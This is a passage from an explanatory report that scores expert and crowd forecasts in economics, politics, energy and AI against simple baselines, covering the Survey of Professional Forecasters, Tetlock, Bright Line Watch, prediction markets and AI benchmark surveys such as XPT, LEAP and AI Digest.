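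Some of the panel's skill in forecasting the current quarter came from having newer data than the autoregression. Panellists usually knew the first month's unemployment and interest rates when they answered. When Stark gave the autoregression the same figures, the panel's skill fell from 0.40 to 0.15 for unemployment and from 0.57 to 0.21 for interest rates. Newer data doesn't explain all of the skill, though, because the panel still had a skill of 0.21 for unemployment four quarters ahead.

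These results come from an unusually calm period that ended just before the financial crisis. A steady economy leaves forecasters less to predict, so it does not necessarily make them look more skilled. D'Agostino and Whelan found in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation* that both the Federal Reserve and commercial forecasters had a much smaller advantage over naive rules after 1991.

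Doelp (2023), in *Forecast Accuracy and Forecaster Disagreement in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, extended the comparison to 2017 and asked whether a divided panel is less useful. He compared the survey's forecasts with a simple autoregression on nine economic figures, at four horizons and with four versions of the official data, for 144 combinations in all. The panel's disagreement made a statistically significant difference in 56 of them, and in all 56 the economists did better relative to the autoregression when they had disagreed more in the previous survey.

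Economists disagree most around recessions, when a rule based on the recent past is likely to do especially badly. This may help explain Doelp's result, which is surprising if one thinks of disagreement as a sign of ignorance. The result also concerns relative accuracy, so a divided panel may make larger errors than usual and still be worth consulting. Many of the 56 results involve the same quarters, so they amount to far fewer than 56 separate confirmations.

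### Stated confidence and actual errors

Panellists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) also divide 100% probability among ranges of outcomes, such as growth of 0 to 1% or 1 to 2%. *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Campbell and Moore, 2024) compares the economists' confidence with their accuracy in 16,559 forecasts made since 1968. On average, the economists were 53% confident but correct only 23% of the time (The Irish Times, 2024). Even when they were 100% sure, they were right only about two-thirds of the time.

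Campbell and Moore explored one half of the data first and gave priority to results that also held in the other half, which reduces the risk of finding a pattern by luck. They found little sign that the economists were consistently too optimistic about the economy, but the economists were too sure of the particular outcome they expected, according to *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024).

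How overconfident they are depends on how far ahead they are looking. Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post by Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed, covers SPF forecasts of growth and inflation from 1982 to 2022. He and his co-authors turned each economist's ranges into a full probability distribution and calculated:

Overconfidence ratio = squared error / variance of the economist's own distribution

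An average ratio of 1 means that errors were as large as the economists expected. At horizons between one and two years, the ratio was roughly 2 to 4, which means typical errors were 1.4 to 2 times as large as expected. In the last nine months or so before the outcome, the ratio fell below 1, so the economists forecast slightly better than they expected. For inflation, the margins of error were too wide to rule out good calibration at any horizon.

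This seems at odds with the large overall gap that Campbell and Moore found, perhaps partly because the two teams measured uncertainty differently. Del Negro found that the method used to turn ranges into distributions made a big difference, especially at long horizons. The exact size of the economists' overconfidence is therefore uncertain, but both studies suggest that readers should widen the ranges economists give for a year or more ahead.

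### Forecasting recessions

A panel can do well on average and still miss the changes people most want to know about. In autumn 2000, none of 50 forecasters in the Blue Chip survey predicted a recession the following year, according to the economist Dean Baker. On average, SPF panellists expected growth of 3.3% in 2001, but it was 0.8%. Economists at BNP Paribas found that large errors like this tend to accompany recessions, and that SPF panellists underestimate how deep recessions will be.

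Economists made the opposite mistake in October 2022, when they expected a recession that did not happen. Inflation was high and the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates quickly. Economists surveyed by the Wall Street Journal put the chance of a recession in the next 12 months at 63%, on average. The economy grew by more than 2% in 2023, and unemployment stayed below 4%. The forecast's squared error was 0.40, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

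But the economists had not generally expected a catastrophe. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, had warned that reducing inflation might take one year of 10% unemployment or five years at 6%. Nobody in the Survey of Professional Forecasters expected anything that bad, according to *Can economists get anything right?*. Someone who remembers only that economists predicted a recession may overestimate their error.

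One miss is weak evidence against a panel, since events with a 63% chance fail to happen 37% of the time. The Journal's surveys in January and April 2023 both put the average probability of a recession at 61%, but these two forecasts and the 63% forecast should not be counted as three separate failures. Their 12-month periods overlapped heavily, and all three failed because the same recession never came. Researchers need many separate business cycles to judge how well economists forecast recessions, and the US has had only a handful since the SPF began.

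### Predicting the results of experiments

A randomised experiment compares a random group that gets a treatment with one that does not. Most Clark Center statements have no such comparison to check them against, so forecasts of experimental results are the closest thing to a scored record of economists' causal claims.

DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 academic experts to predict how hard people would work at a dull task. Thousands of online workers spent ten minutes alternately pressing two keyboard keys. Some earned more for each batch of presses, while others worked for charity, heard how well other people had done or had a different incentive. The academics saw the results for three groups and predicted the average score in 15 others.

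The experts' average forecast was close to the actual results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Citations, academic rank and field were not related to accuracy, so an organiser who had relied on only the most eminent expert would probably have done much worse. The experts as a group made smaller errors than students and online workers, but they were no better at ranking the incentives from least to most effective.

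A single experiment shows only how well people predict one kind of behaviour. In *Forecasting research results*, Vivalt (2020) argued for a common platform to collect predictions for many studies. One benefit would be that studies finding no effect become more informative, because researchers could show that experts had expected one. The Social Science Prediction Platform grew out of this idea.

DellaVigna and Vivalt later analysed the platform's first 100 projects, 66 of which had results, in *Forecasting Social Science* (2025). On average, forecasters overestimated the effects of treatments, but larger predicted effects tended to go with larger actual ones. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the particular field made no difference. More confident forecasters were, if anything, less accurate, which is a reason to be wary of weighting the Clark Center's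 votes by confidence.

Both studies support trusting the average of many economists more than any single economist. It is less clear how far this applies to votes on national policy. Forecasters on the platform usually know exactly what the treatment is, who will receive it and when the researchers will measure the result. An economist judging a tariff has to predict how other countries, companies and the central bank will respond, and may never learn whether the prediction was right.

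### Tetlock's political experts

Tetlock's study of political forecasting lasted about twenty years. He collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. They predicted, for example, whether a government would keep its majority or a country's defence spending would rise, usually by choosing "more", "less" or "about the same". Most forecasts were for one, three or five years ahead.

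In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock compared the experts with several baselines. One gave each outcome an equal chance, like throwing darts at a board, another used how often each outcome had happened in the past, and others extrapolated the recent trend. He reported that the experts did worse than simple extrapolation and much worse than statistical models. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) sums up their performance as "barely more predictive than dart-throwing chimps". Many were also far too confident. According to *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, experts who were at least 80% certain were right only 45% of the time.

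Bryan Caplan, who had criticised the Chicago panel's political balance, defended the experts in a 2007 review of Tetlock's book. He argued that Tetlock had picked questions hard enough to interest specialists and left out ones they would have found too easy. Experts know a great deal that other people don't, but little of it helps on questions chosen because experts disagree about them. Berkeley students who answered some of Tetlock's questions did considerably worse than the experts.

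This is a good objection to the comparison with chimps. If Tetlock had asked in 1988 whether France would still be a democracy in 1993, every expert would have beaten random guessing. The objection is weaker against the comparison with extrapolation, because a rule that predicts more of the same would also have got France right. The missing questions would help experts beat that rule only if they involved changes that specialists could foresee but the trend did not show. In 1988, for instance, anyone who knew Hong Kong's treaty arrangements could have predicted that China would take it over in 1997, while a prediction of no change would have been wrong. Nobody knows how many such questions a fair sample of world politics would contain.

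Experts may also do better on subjects that change slowly. *Long range subjective probability* scored forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 about national borders and nuclear weapons, some of which could not be scored until 2022. Specialists were more accurate than other experts about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not about which borders would change. Expertise therefore sometimes helped even over 25 years, though this doesn't show that the specialists would have beaten a simple rule.

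### Threats to American democracy

Bright Line Watch has regularly surveyed political scientists about US democracy since 2017. In some surveys, it also asks them to estimate the chance of particular events, such as a president pardoning his associates or more than ten people dying in violence over election results. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* scored forecasts of 69 events that were clearly bad for democracy and had known outcomes, with an average of 254 forecasts per event.

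On average, the experts gave these events about a 45% chance of happening, but only 22% of the events did. When individual experts gave a chance of 40–50%, the event happened less than a quarter of the time, and when they gave more than 90%, it happened 61% of the time. Only their forecasts below 10% were about right.

Aggregating the answers helped. Of the 40 events with a median forecast below 50%, only one happened. Of the 16 with a median above 75%, 13 did. About 15 of the 69 events (22%) happened in total, so only about one of the 13 events with medians in between did. When the Bright Line Watch median was 60%, the event's chance of happening was therefore much closer to zero than to 50%.

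Little also adjusted the forecasts for pessimism, using a curve fitted to past forecasts and outcomes. The table compares the Brier scores with two baselines. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, and predicting that none of the events will happen scores 0.22.

| Forecast | Brier score | Skill against always saying 50% | Skill against "none will happen" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual experts | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
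| Individual experts, adjusted | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Median | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Median, adjusted | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

(Little says that the individual forecasts improved on chance by 13%, but a score of 0.20 implies about 20%.)

The unadjusted median beat both baselines but scored about the same as giving every event a 22% chance. Nobody knew the 22% figure in advance, but a forecaster who had noticed that most of these events don't happen could have come close. The adjusted scores are probably too favorable, because Little fitted the curves to the same 69 events he used to score them.

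Little acknowledges that the outcomes are also linked. In the October 2024 survey, experts gave the events an average chance of 44%, but only 11% happened. Several questions concerned disputes over that year's election, and Donald Trump's victory probably made many of those disputes less likely at once. Little still doubts that the pessimism was due to chance, because it was large and appeared in all four surveys he used.

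Experts who mainly studied American politics were the most accurate, though they overestimated the danger by almost 20 percentage points. People who had completed at least ten of the surveys were more accurate than those who had completed one or two. The experts who gave US democracy the lowest ratings were only slightly more accurate than someone who always answered 50%. A panel's average can therefore depend on how many of its most worried members take part.

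New questions provide a better test of the adjustment. In November 2024, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the Senate parliamentarian, the official who interprets the chamber's rules, would be removed by the end of June 2025. The parliamentarian kept her job, so the adjusted forecast of 14% was more accurate, though a single question is weak evidence that the adjustment works in general.

By July 2026, Bright Line Watch was routinely adjusting its experts' median forecasts. It also put six of its Metaculus questions to the experts, so researchers will be able to compare the groups on the same questions. One question was whether two or more losing candidates in competitive races for governor or the Senate would refuse to concede after the 2026 elections. The adjusted expert forecast was 14%, the Metaculus forecast was 17%, and forecasts from three AI systems ranged from 26% to 42%.

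### Energy costs and Japan's technology surveys

Energy experts have tended to expect too little progress, whereas political scientists expected too many bad events. Meng and co-authors (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, compared experts' past cost forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. They also calculated what simple rules would have predicted from the data available at the time.

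Some of these rules assume that costs fall by a constant percentage each year. Others follow Wright's law, which says that costs fall by a constant percentage every time the total amount ever produced doubles. If the percentage is *L*, the cost after *n* doublings is:

New cost = old cost × (1 − L)ⁿ

With an *L* of 20%, three doublings would cut the cost by 49%. Overall, the fitted trends came closer to the real costs than the experts' forecasts did. But both usually underestimated how far costs would fall, probably because government support and growing markets were changing the whole energy sector.

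The comparison is slightly unfair to the experts. Meng and co-authors constructed the trend forecasts afterwards, when researchers already knew that trends like these had worked well for technologies such as solar panels. The forecasting rules used only old data, but Meng and co-authors could choose the rules with hindsight. The six technologies also shared many of the same policies and markets, so they amount to fewer than six independent tests.

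Experts also underestimated how fast the cost of wind power would fall. In 2015, Ryan Wiser of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and his colleagues surveyed 163 experts, who expected costs to fall steadily. Costs fell much faster over the next five years, and when Wiser's team ran a new survey in 2020, experts' forecasts for 2050 were about half those from 2015. The experts had responded to the evidence, but anyone who had relied on the first survey would have planned for costs that were too high.

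Japan's government has used the Delphi method since 1971 to survey thousands of experts, roughly every five years, about when they expect particular technological advances to become reality. About two decades after the early surveys, reviewers judged that roughly two-thirds of the advances had been at least partly realised.

This high rate is hard to interpret. The reviewers had a lot of freedom in deciding what counted as "partly", and a list of modest advances would score higher than a list of ambitious ones. The rate is also a poor measure of timing, since an advance expected in 1980 that arrived in 1990 would still count after twenty years. Without a baseline, such as the share of similar advances that engineers outside the panel would have expected, the result can't show that the experts had any skill.

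### A million forecasts from open platforms

Anyone can join an open forecasting platform. On some, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents on a contract that pays one dollar implies a probability of about 70%. Others collect probabilities directly and reward accuracy with points and prizes.

In October 2026, a team led by Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University published an analysis of 1,014,122 forecasts from the platforms Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The forecasts covered 12 subjects over a decade, according to Avi Blizovsky's report for the Israeli science website Hayadan, *מחקר מאוניברסיטת תל אביב* (2026). Their time horizons ranged from hours to years, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026).

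Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied. But the platforms' probabilities were too high for military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for elections. If forecasts are 10 points too high on half the questions and 10 points too low on the other half, the errors cancel out and the average error is zero, even though the forecasts for every subject need correcting.

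*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that prices for political questions on Kalshi and Polymarket were often too close to 50%. Events priced at 70% happened more than 70% of the time, and those priced at 30% happened less than 30% of the time. Calibration also changed with the time left until the outcome. The paper recommends taking both the subject and the time left into account before reading a price as a probability.

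Forecasts on the platforms overestimated how likely technological events were, while the energy experts underestimated technological progress. Both findings can be right, because many platform questions are about whether a company or government will do something specific by a deadline, and a single delay can make the answer "no". Costs depend on thousands of small improvements, so no single delay matters much. An expert panel might therefore be too cautious about how cheap a technology will become and too hopeful about when a particular product will arrive.

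The million forecasts do not show that open platforms beat expert panels. Platform users can update their forecasts until shortly before an event, while a panel may answer once, a year or more ahead. The good overall result is also about calibration, and does not show how much better the platforms did than a simple rule or how experts would have done on the same questions.

### The scored records side by side

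| Field | Horizon | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US growth | Current quarter | Autoregression | 19% less error |
| US growth | Four quarters | Autoregression | No clear difference |
| US unemployment | Current quarter to four quarters | Autoregression | 29–40% less error |
| US long-term interest rates | Four quarters | No change | No better |
| US economic forecasts, stated confidence | Various | Perfect calibration | 53% confident, 23% correct |
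| US recession forecast of October 2022 | 12 months | Always saying 50% | Worse, but only one event |
| Results of a work experiment | Until the results | Individual experts | The average forecast beat 96% of them |
| World politics | 1–5 years | Simple extrapolation | Worse |
| Threats to US democracy, unadjusted median | Varied by question | "None will happen" | 23% lower Brier score, but far too pessimistic |
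| Energy costs | To 2019 from various years | Fitted cost trends | Worse |
| Wind power costs | 5 years | None | Costs fell much faster than expected |
| Japanese technology surveys | About 20 years | None | About two-thirds at least partly realised |
| Open forecasting platforms | Hours to years | Perfect calibration | Close overall, biased in some subjects |

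## Scoring panels and surveys about AI

Forecasts about AI have a much shorter record than forecasts about the economy, and most of the questions are still open. Where the outcomes are known, forecasters usually underestimated how well AI would do on tests. They overestimated some of its effects on the wider world and underestimated others.

### The 2022 tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022, with 172 questions for 169 domain experts and superforecasters. By mid-2025, 38 near-term questions had known outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. These questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

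Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat either "no change" or a rule that continued the recent trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the median was more accurate than about 84% of participants. Even so, there was only weak evidence that the median beat "no change", and none that it beat the trend rule.

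The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. AI did not fit this pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| Achievement | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
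| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A forecast of "no change" would have given each of these achievements a probability of zero, for a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. The experts scored 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82, so their skill against "no change" was 0.42 and 0.18. But someone who always answered 50% would have scored 0.25, better than either group. The comparison also favours forecasters who give high probabilities, because it includes only things that AI achieved, so the correct answer is always "yes".

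A fairer check is how surprising the averages are. Suppose each figure is the chance a group gave to AI doing at least as well as it did. A well-calibrated forecaster's figures would average 50% over many questions. On four independent questions, they would average 24.6% or less about 4% of the time, and 9.7% or less about 0.1% of the time.

The Olympiad question should arguably be left out. It asked for the year AI would first win gold, so it could resolve by 2025 only if AI succeeded early. Without it, the experts' average rises to 30%, and a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly about 12% of the time. The superforecasters' average rises to 12%, and a well-calibrated forecaster would still do that badly less than 1% of the time. The same advances in language models lay behind all these results, so the real chances of doing that badly are higher. The superforecasters almost certainly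 expected too little progress, but the evidence that the experts did is weaker.

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

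The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields. This made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate, which may be one reason the two groups tied overall.

### Five benchmarks and a moving starting point

The website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI's progress during 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that runs some of the tests involved, analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The 421 participants came mostly through social media and AI Digest's newsletter, so they were hardly typical even of people who work on AI. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half of the participants expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as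 human extinction.

Part-way through the survey, OpenAI announced o3, a model that did much better than its predecessors on several tests. Some participants therefore started from older scores than others. The last column gives the median forecast's skill relative to a forecast of "no change", with error measured as the distance between forecast and outcome.

| Test | Score at the start | Median forecast | Score at the end of 2025 | Skill |
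|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% | 0.73 or 0.23 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 or 0.96 |

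On Cybench, the forecast missed by 20 percentage points and a forecast of no change would have missed by 47, so the skill is 1 − 20/47, or 0.57. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast missed by 7.1 points. A forecast of no change would have missed by 25.9 points if it started from 55%, which gives a skill of 0.73, but by 9.2 points if it started from 71.7%, which gives a skill of 0.23. A forecast with a larger miss can therefore have a higher skill, and the skill on SWE-bench Verified depends mostly on the starting score.

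Whether a forecast beats "no change" can depend on the starting score. Fifteen people answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), and their combined prediction was 65.7%, which was 25 points too high. That forecast beats "no change" if the starting score is 2% (a skill of 0.35), but not if it is 24% (a skill of −0.50).

The AI Digest group's almost perfect forecast for FrontierMath was also partly luck. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was about 30% too low before o3's announcement and about 10% too high afterwards. Combining the two sets of forecasts cancelled much of the error.

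Some of these scores are uncertain. The RE-Bench result comes from five of the benchmark's seven problems, and two models that might have done better, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, were never tested on it. OSWorld's organisers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the test used to resolve the question was not quite the one participants had forecast. Epoch AI raised its OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, which doubled the forecast's error and cut its skill from 0.85 to 0.74.

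Participants could also add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified contained the answer, compared with 70% for Cybench and 58% for the revenue of AI companies. Across all seven questions with ranges, the figure was about 77%, which is close to the target and much better than the economists' record in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. But only about a third of participants gave usable ranges, and they may have been the more careful ones. All the ranges for a question are also checked against the same outcome, so the 77% figure is based on only seven outcomes.

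People who expected HLMI by 2030 made higher forecasts for the benchmarks than people who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate (p = 0.39), so a year of results gave neither much reason to change its mind about HLMI.

### Risk levels, revenue and public concern

The AI Digest survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median participant gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium for cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise for autonomy (which includes a model's ability to improve itself or avoid shutdown) and 30% for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. The forecasts' Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the score for always answering 50%. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no outcome because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

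Many participants doubted that models would help experts invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But OpenAI's definition of "high" also covered models that give real help to people with only basic training, and GPT-5.2 seemed to meet it by the end of the year. Epoch AI points to another 2025 study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI would help such people.

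On the last two questions, the median participant was wrong in opposite directions.

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 |
| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | −6.9 |

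The $4.7 billion figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the newer figure gives $19.2 billion, but revenue grew nearly fivefold, so the old figure explains only a small part of the miss.

The forecast for public concern was off by only 1.4 percentage points, but its score looks very bad because public opinion barely moved, which made a prediction of "no change" almost perfect. Epoch AI suspects that many people picked a small round number, but a few expected more than 5%, partly because they thought AI would disrupt the job market enough to alarm people.

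### LEAP forecasts already overtaken

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several LEAP forecasts with later results. Todd writes about AI and is a member of the panel. The table adds figures from LEAP's publications.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Median expert: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming | Median expert: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
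| METR's 80% time horizon | Median expert: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work done with the help of AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The other comparisons need more care than the revenue one, where the forecast and the result cover the same two companies and use the same kind of figure.

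FrontierMath changed between the forecast and the result. The version in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* has 350 problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems and cut the total to 338. If the official answer to a problem is wrong, a model that solves it correctly loses the point. If a fifth of the old answers were wrong, a model that scores 94% on the corrected test would score only about 75% on the old one. So the 75% forecast may have been less of an underestimate than the table suggests. Still, the median expert expected the best AI to fail a quarter of these problems in 2030, and by September 2026 it was failing only about one in 17 on the corrected version.

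The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey that closed on 20 December 2025. Soon afterwards, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro, the score the median expert had expected at the end of 2030. The benchmark's problems change regularly and a later set may be harder, but the institute counts the best score on any set, so the final figure cannot be lower than 33%.

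The test is also small. According to a comment below the institute's post, the hard set had 15 problems, and no model had solved more than one when the panel answered. GPT-5.2 solved five, or 33%, but with so few problems that score is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 62%. The experts were clearly too cautious about the best score, which they were asked to forecast, but they may have been less wrong about how well models write difficult programs in general.

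Todd says that most forecasters expected a METR time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI had already reached it in April. The Forecasting Research Institute reported medians of 3 hours for the public, 3.4 for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, so METR's May estimate exceeded only the public's forecast. Todd predicted six hours and in October thought this was on track. If the final figure is six hours, the median expert will have a skill of 0.42 against a forecast of "no change" from 1.5 hours, having predicted a rise but underestimated its size.

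The forecast for work done with AI may also have been too low because LEAP's members saw a starting figure of 2%, which researchers later revised to about 4.1%. A member who answered 4% expected AI use to double. If the 5.7% belongs to the revised series, use rose by about 40%. In that case, the forecast overestimated the growth in AI use even though it was too low for the level.

Like scoring only the questions that resolve early, counting overtaken forecasts is one-sided, because nobody can show before 2030 that a forecast for 2030 was too high. The questions with deadlines in 2025 and 2026 are a fairer test, and the forecasts for them were mostly too low as well.

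LEAP's medians also don't reflect the minority who expected much higher scores. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 23% of experts gave a median forecast of at least 90% on FrontierMath by 2030, and a quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro by then. Once enough questions have resolved, the institute can check whether the same people were right each time or different people got lucky on different tests.

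### Solving open problems in mathematics

The largest miss concerned mathematical research. At the end of 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers for the fourth wave of ESPAI. According to Todd, their median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

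Researchers who gave a median date of 2054 could still have thought success by 2026 possible, and how surprised they should have been depends on the chance they gave it. A researcher who thought AI had a 50% chance of succeeding within 30 years, and the same chance each year, would have given it about a 4% chance of succeeding by September 2026. Someone who expected AI to improve steadily would have given the early years a lower chance.

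LEAP's members were more optimistic when they answered a similar question in 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%. Todd gave a 7% chance of success by December 2027, and now calls that estimate "woefully off".

Todd's 7% forecast could nevertheless earn an excellent score. The Clay Mathematics Institute's two-year wait runs past December 2027, so LEAP's question may resolve as "no", which would give the forecast a Brier score of 0.005. That score would be a very poor measure of Todd's foresight about mathematics.

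A few people did expect something like this. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". One correct prediction is little evidence of skill, because so many people were predicting different things that somebody was likely to be right.

### Earlier forecasts

Forecasters underestimated AI's test scores in earlier years too. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy paid Metaculus to run a forecasting tournament on AI. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear outcomes. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no overall bias, but only because errors on different kinds of question offset each other. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their forecasts for economic indicators,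 such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, possibly by chance.

Some of these questions had little to do with AI's abilities. Several were about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast a field grows. So the overestimates are weaker evidence about AI than the underestimates.

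The tournament's forecasts were also not very good. Metaculus gave its combined forecasts an average score of 0.7, compared with 2.2 for similar questions on the site. Spreading probability evenly over the possible answers scores zero, and about 70% of the forecasts did better than that. Forecasts with shorter horizons or more forecasters were not noticeably more accurate, although every question already had at least 25 forecasters.

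Respondents to the first wave of ESPAI, in 2016, estimated when AI would reach particular milestones. They gave it a 50% chance of writing a good high-school essay by 2026 and of driving a truck by 2027. Chatbots could write such essays by about 2023. Scoring these forecasts also requires waiting for the slower milestones, and some of the forecast dates are still ahead. Grace and colleagues report that respondents to the 2023 wave gave AI at least a 50% chance by 2028 of composing a song that listeners could not tell from a popular musician's new one and of building a payment-processing website from scratch.

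### Why test scores beat the forecasts

Progress may have sped up. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or fall back to the earlier rate, and many of Todd's own forecasts were about halfway between the two. That hedge was reasonable, but if forecasters gave each path a 50% chance and the faster one came true, their forecasts would be too low on almost every test even if they had made no mistake in their reasoning.

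Another explanation is that people expect progress to continue in a straight line. Todd argues that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so forecasts that keep adding two points a year end up far too low. FrontierMath, where the best score was 40.7% at the end of 2025, offers a rough test. Based on progress during 2025, two simple rules would have predicted these scores for September 2026.

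| Score used for the end of 2024 | Add points at the same rate | Multiply the odds at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | 91% |
| 24% | 53% | 55% |

The actual score was 94%, though on the corrected test. Multiplying the odds instead of adding points would have gained 21 points for someone who started from 2%, but only two for someone who started from 24%. Linear extrapolation explains some of the error, but the choice of starting score mattered more here. OpenAI announced o3 only weeks after the earlier score, so it was largely chance whether its jump fell in 2024 or 2025.

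A straight-line projection did quite well on ForecastBench, where the Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters on the same questions. In October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters had 0.081. AI had been improving by about 0.016 a year, and the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended that trend to project a tie in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. By July 2026 the institute thought that several AI systems had probably caught up (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). That was a few months earlier than projected, but well within the interval.

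Old scores may also have made some forecasts too low. Some AI Digest participants explained that they had based their SWE-bench Verified forecasts on a score of 55%, although o3 had already reached 71.7%. But the median forecast for that test was too high, so anchoring on an old score cannot explain every error. Epoch AI thinks people reacted slightly too much to the new FrontierMath score after o3's announcement. An organiser could measure anchoring with a split ballot that shows half the panel last year's best score and the other half the latest one.

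Forecasters may also have misjudged what AI companies want. Epoch AI reports that many participants expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on Cybench, because a model that is good at hacking invites scrutiny, but the companies published them. Companies also work hard to do well on famous tests, so many engineers are likely to work on a benchmark that attracts many forecasters. Scores can then improve faster than the skills the test was meant to measure.

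These explanations have fewer independent surprises to account for than there seem to be. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld tend to rise with those on the other three benchmarks, perhaps because a more capable model does better at everything. If the correlation between forecasters' errors on the five benchmarks were 0.5, the benchmarks would provide about as much evidence as 1.7 independent tests. The XPT, LEAP and ESPAI add more questions and different people, but the same burst of progress affected many of their results. So although the evidence is strong that forecasters were too cautious about AI between 2022 and 2026, it is much less certain that they always will be. If progress slows, forecasts that assume the recent pace will be too high on many tests at once.

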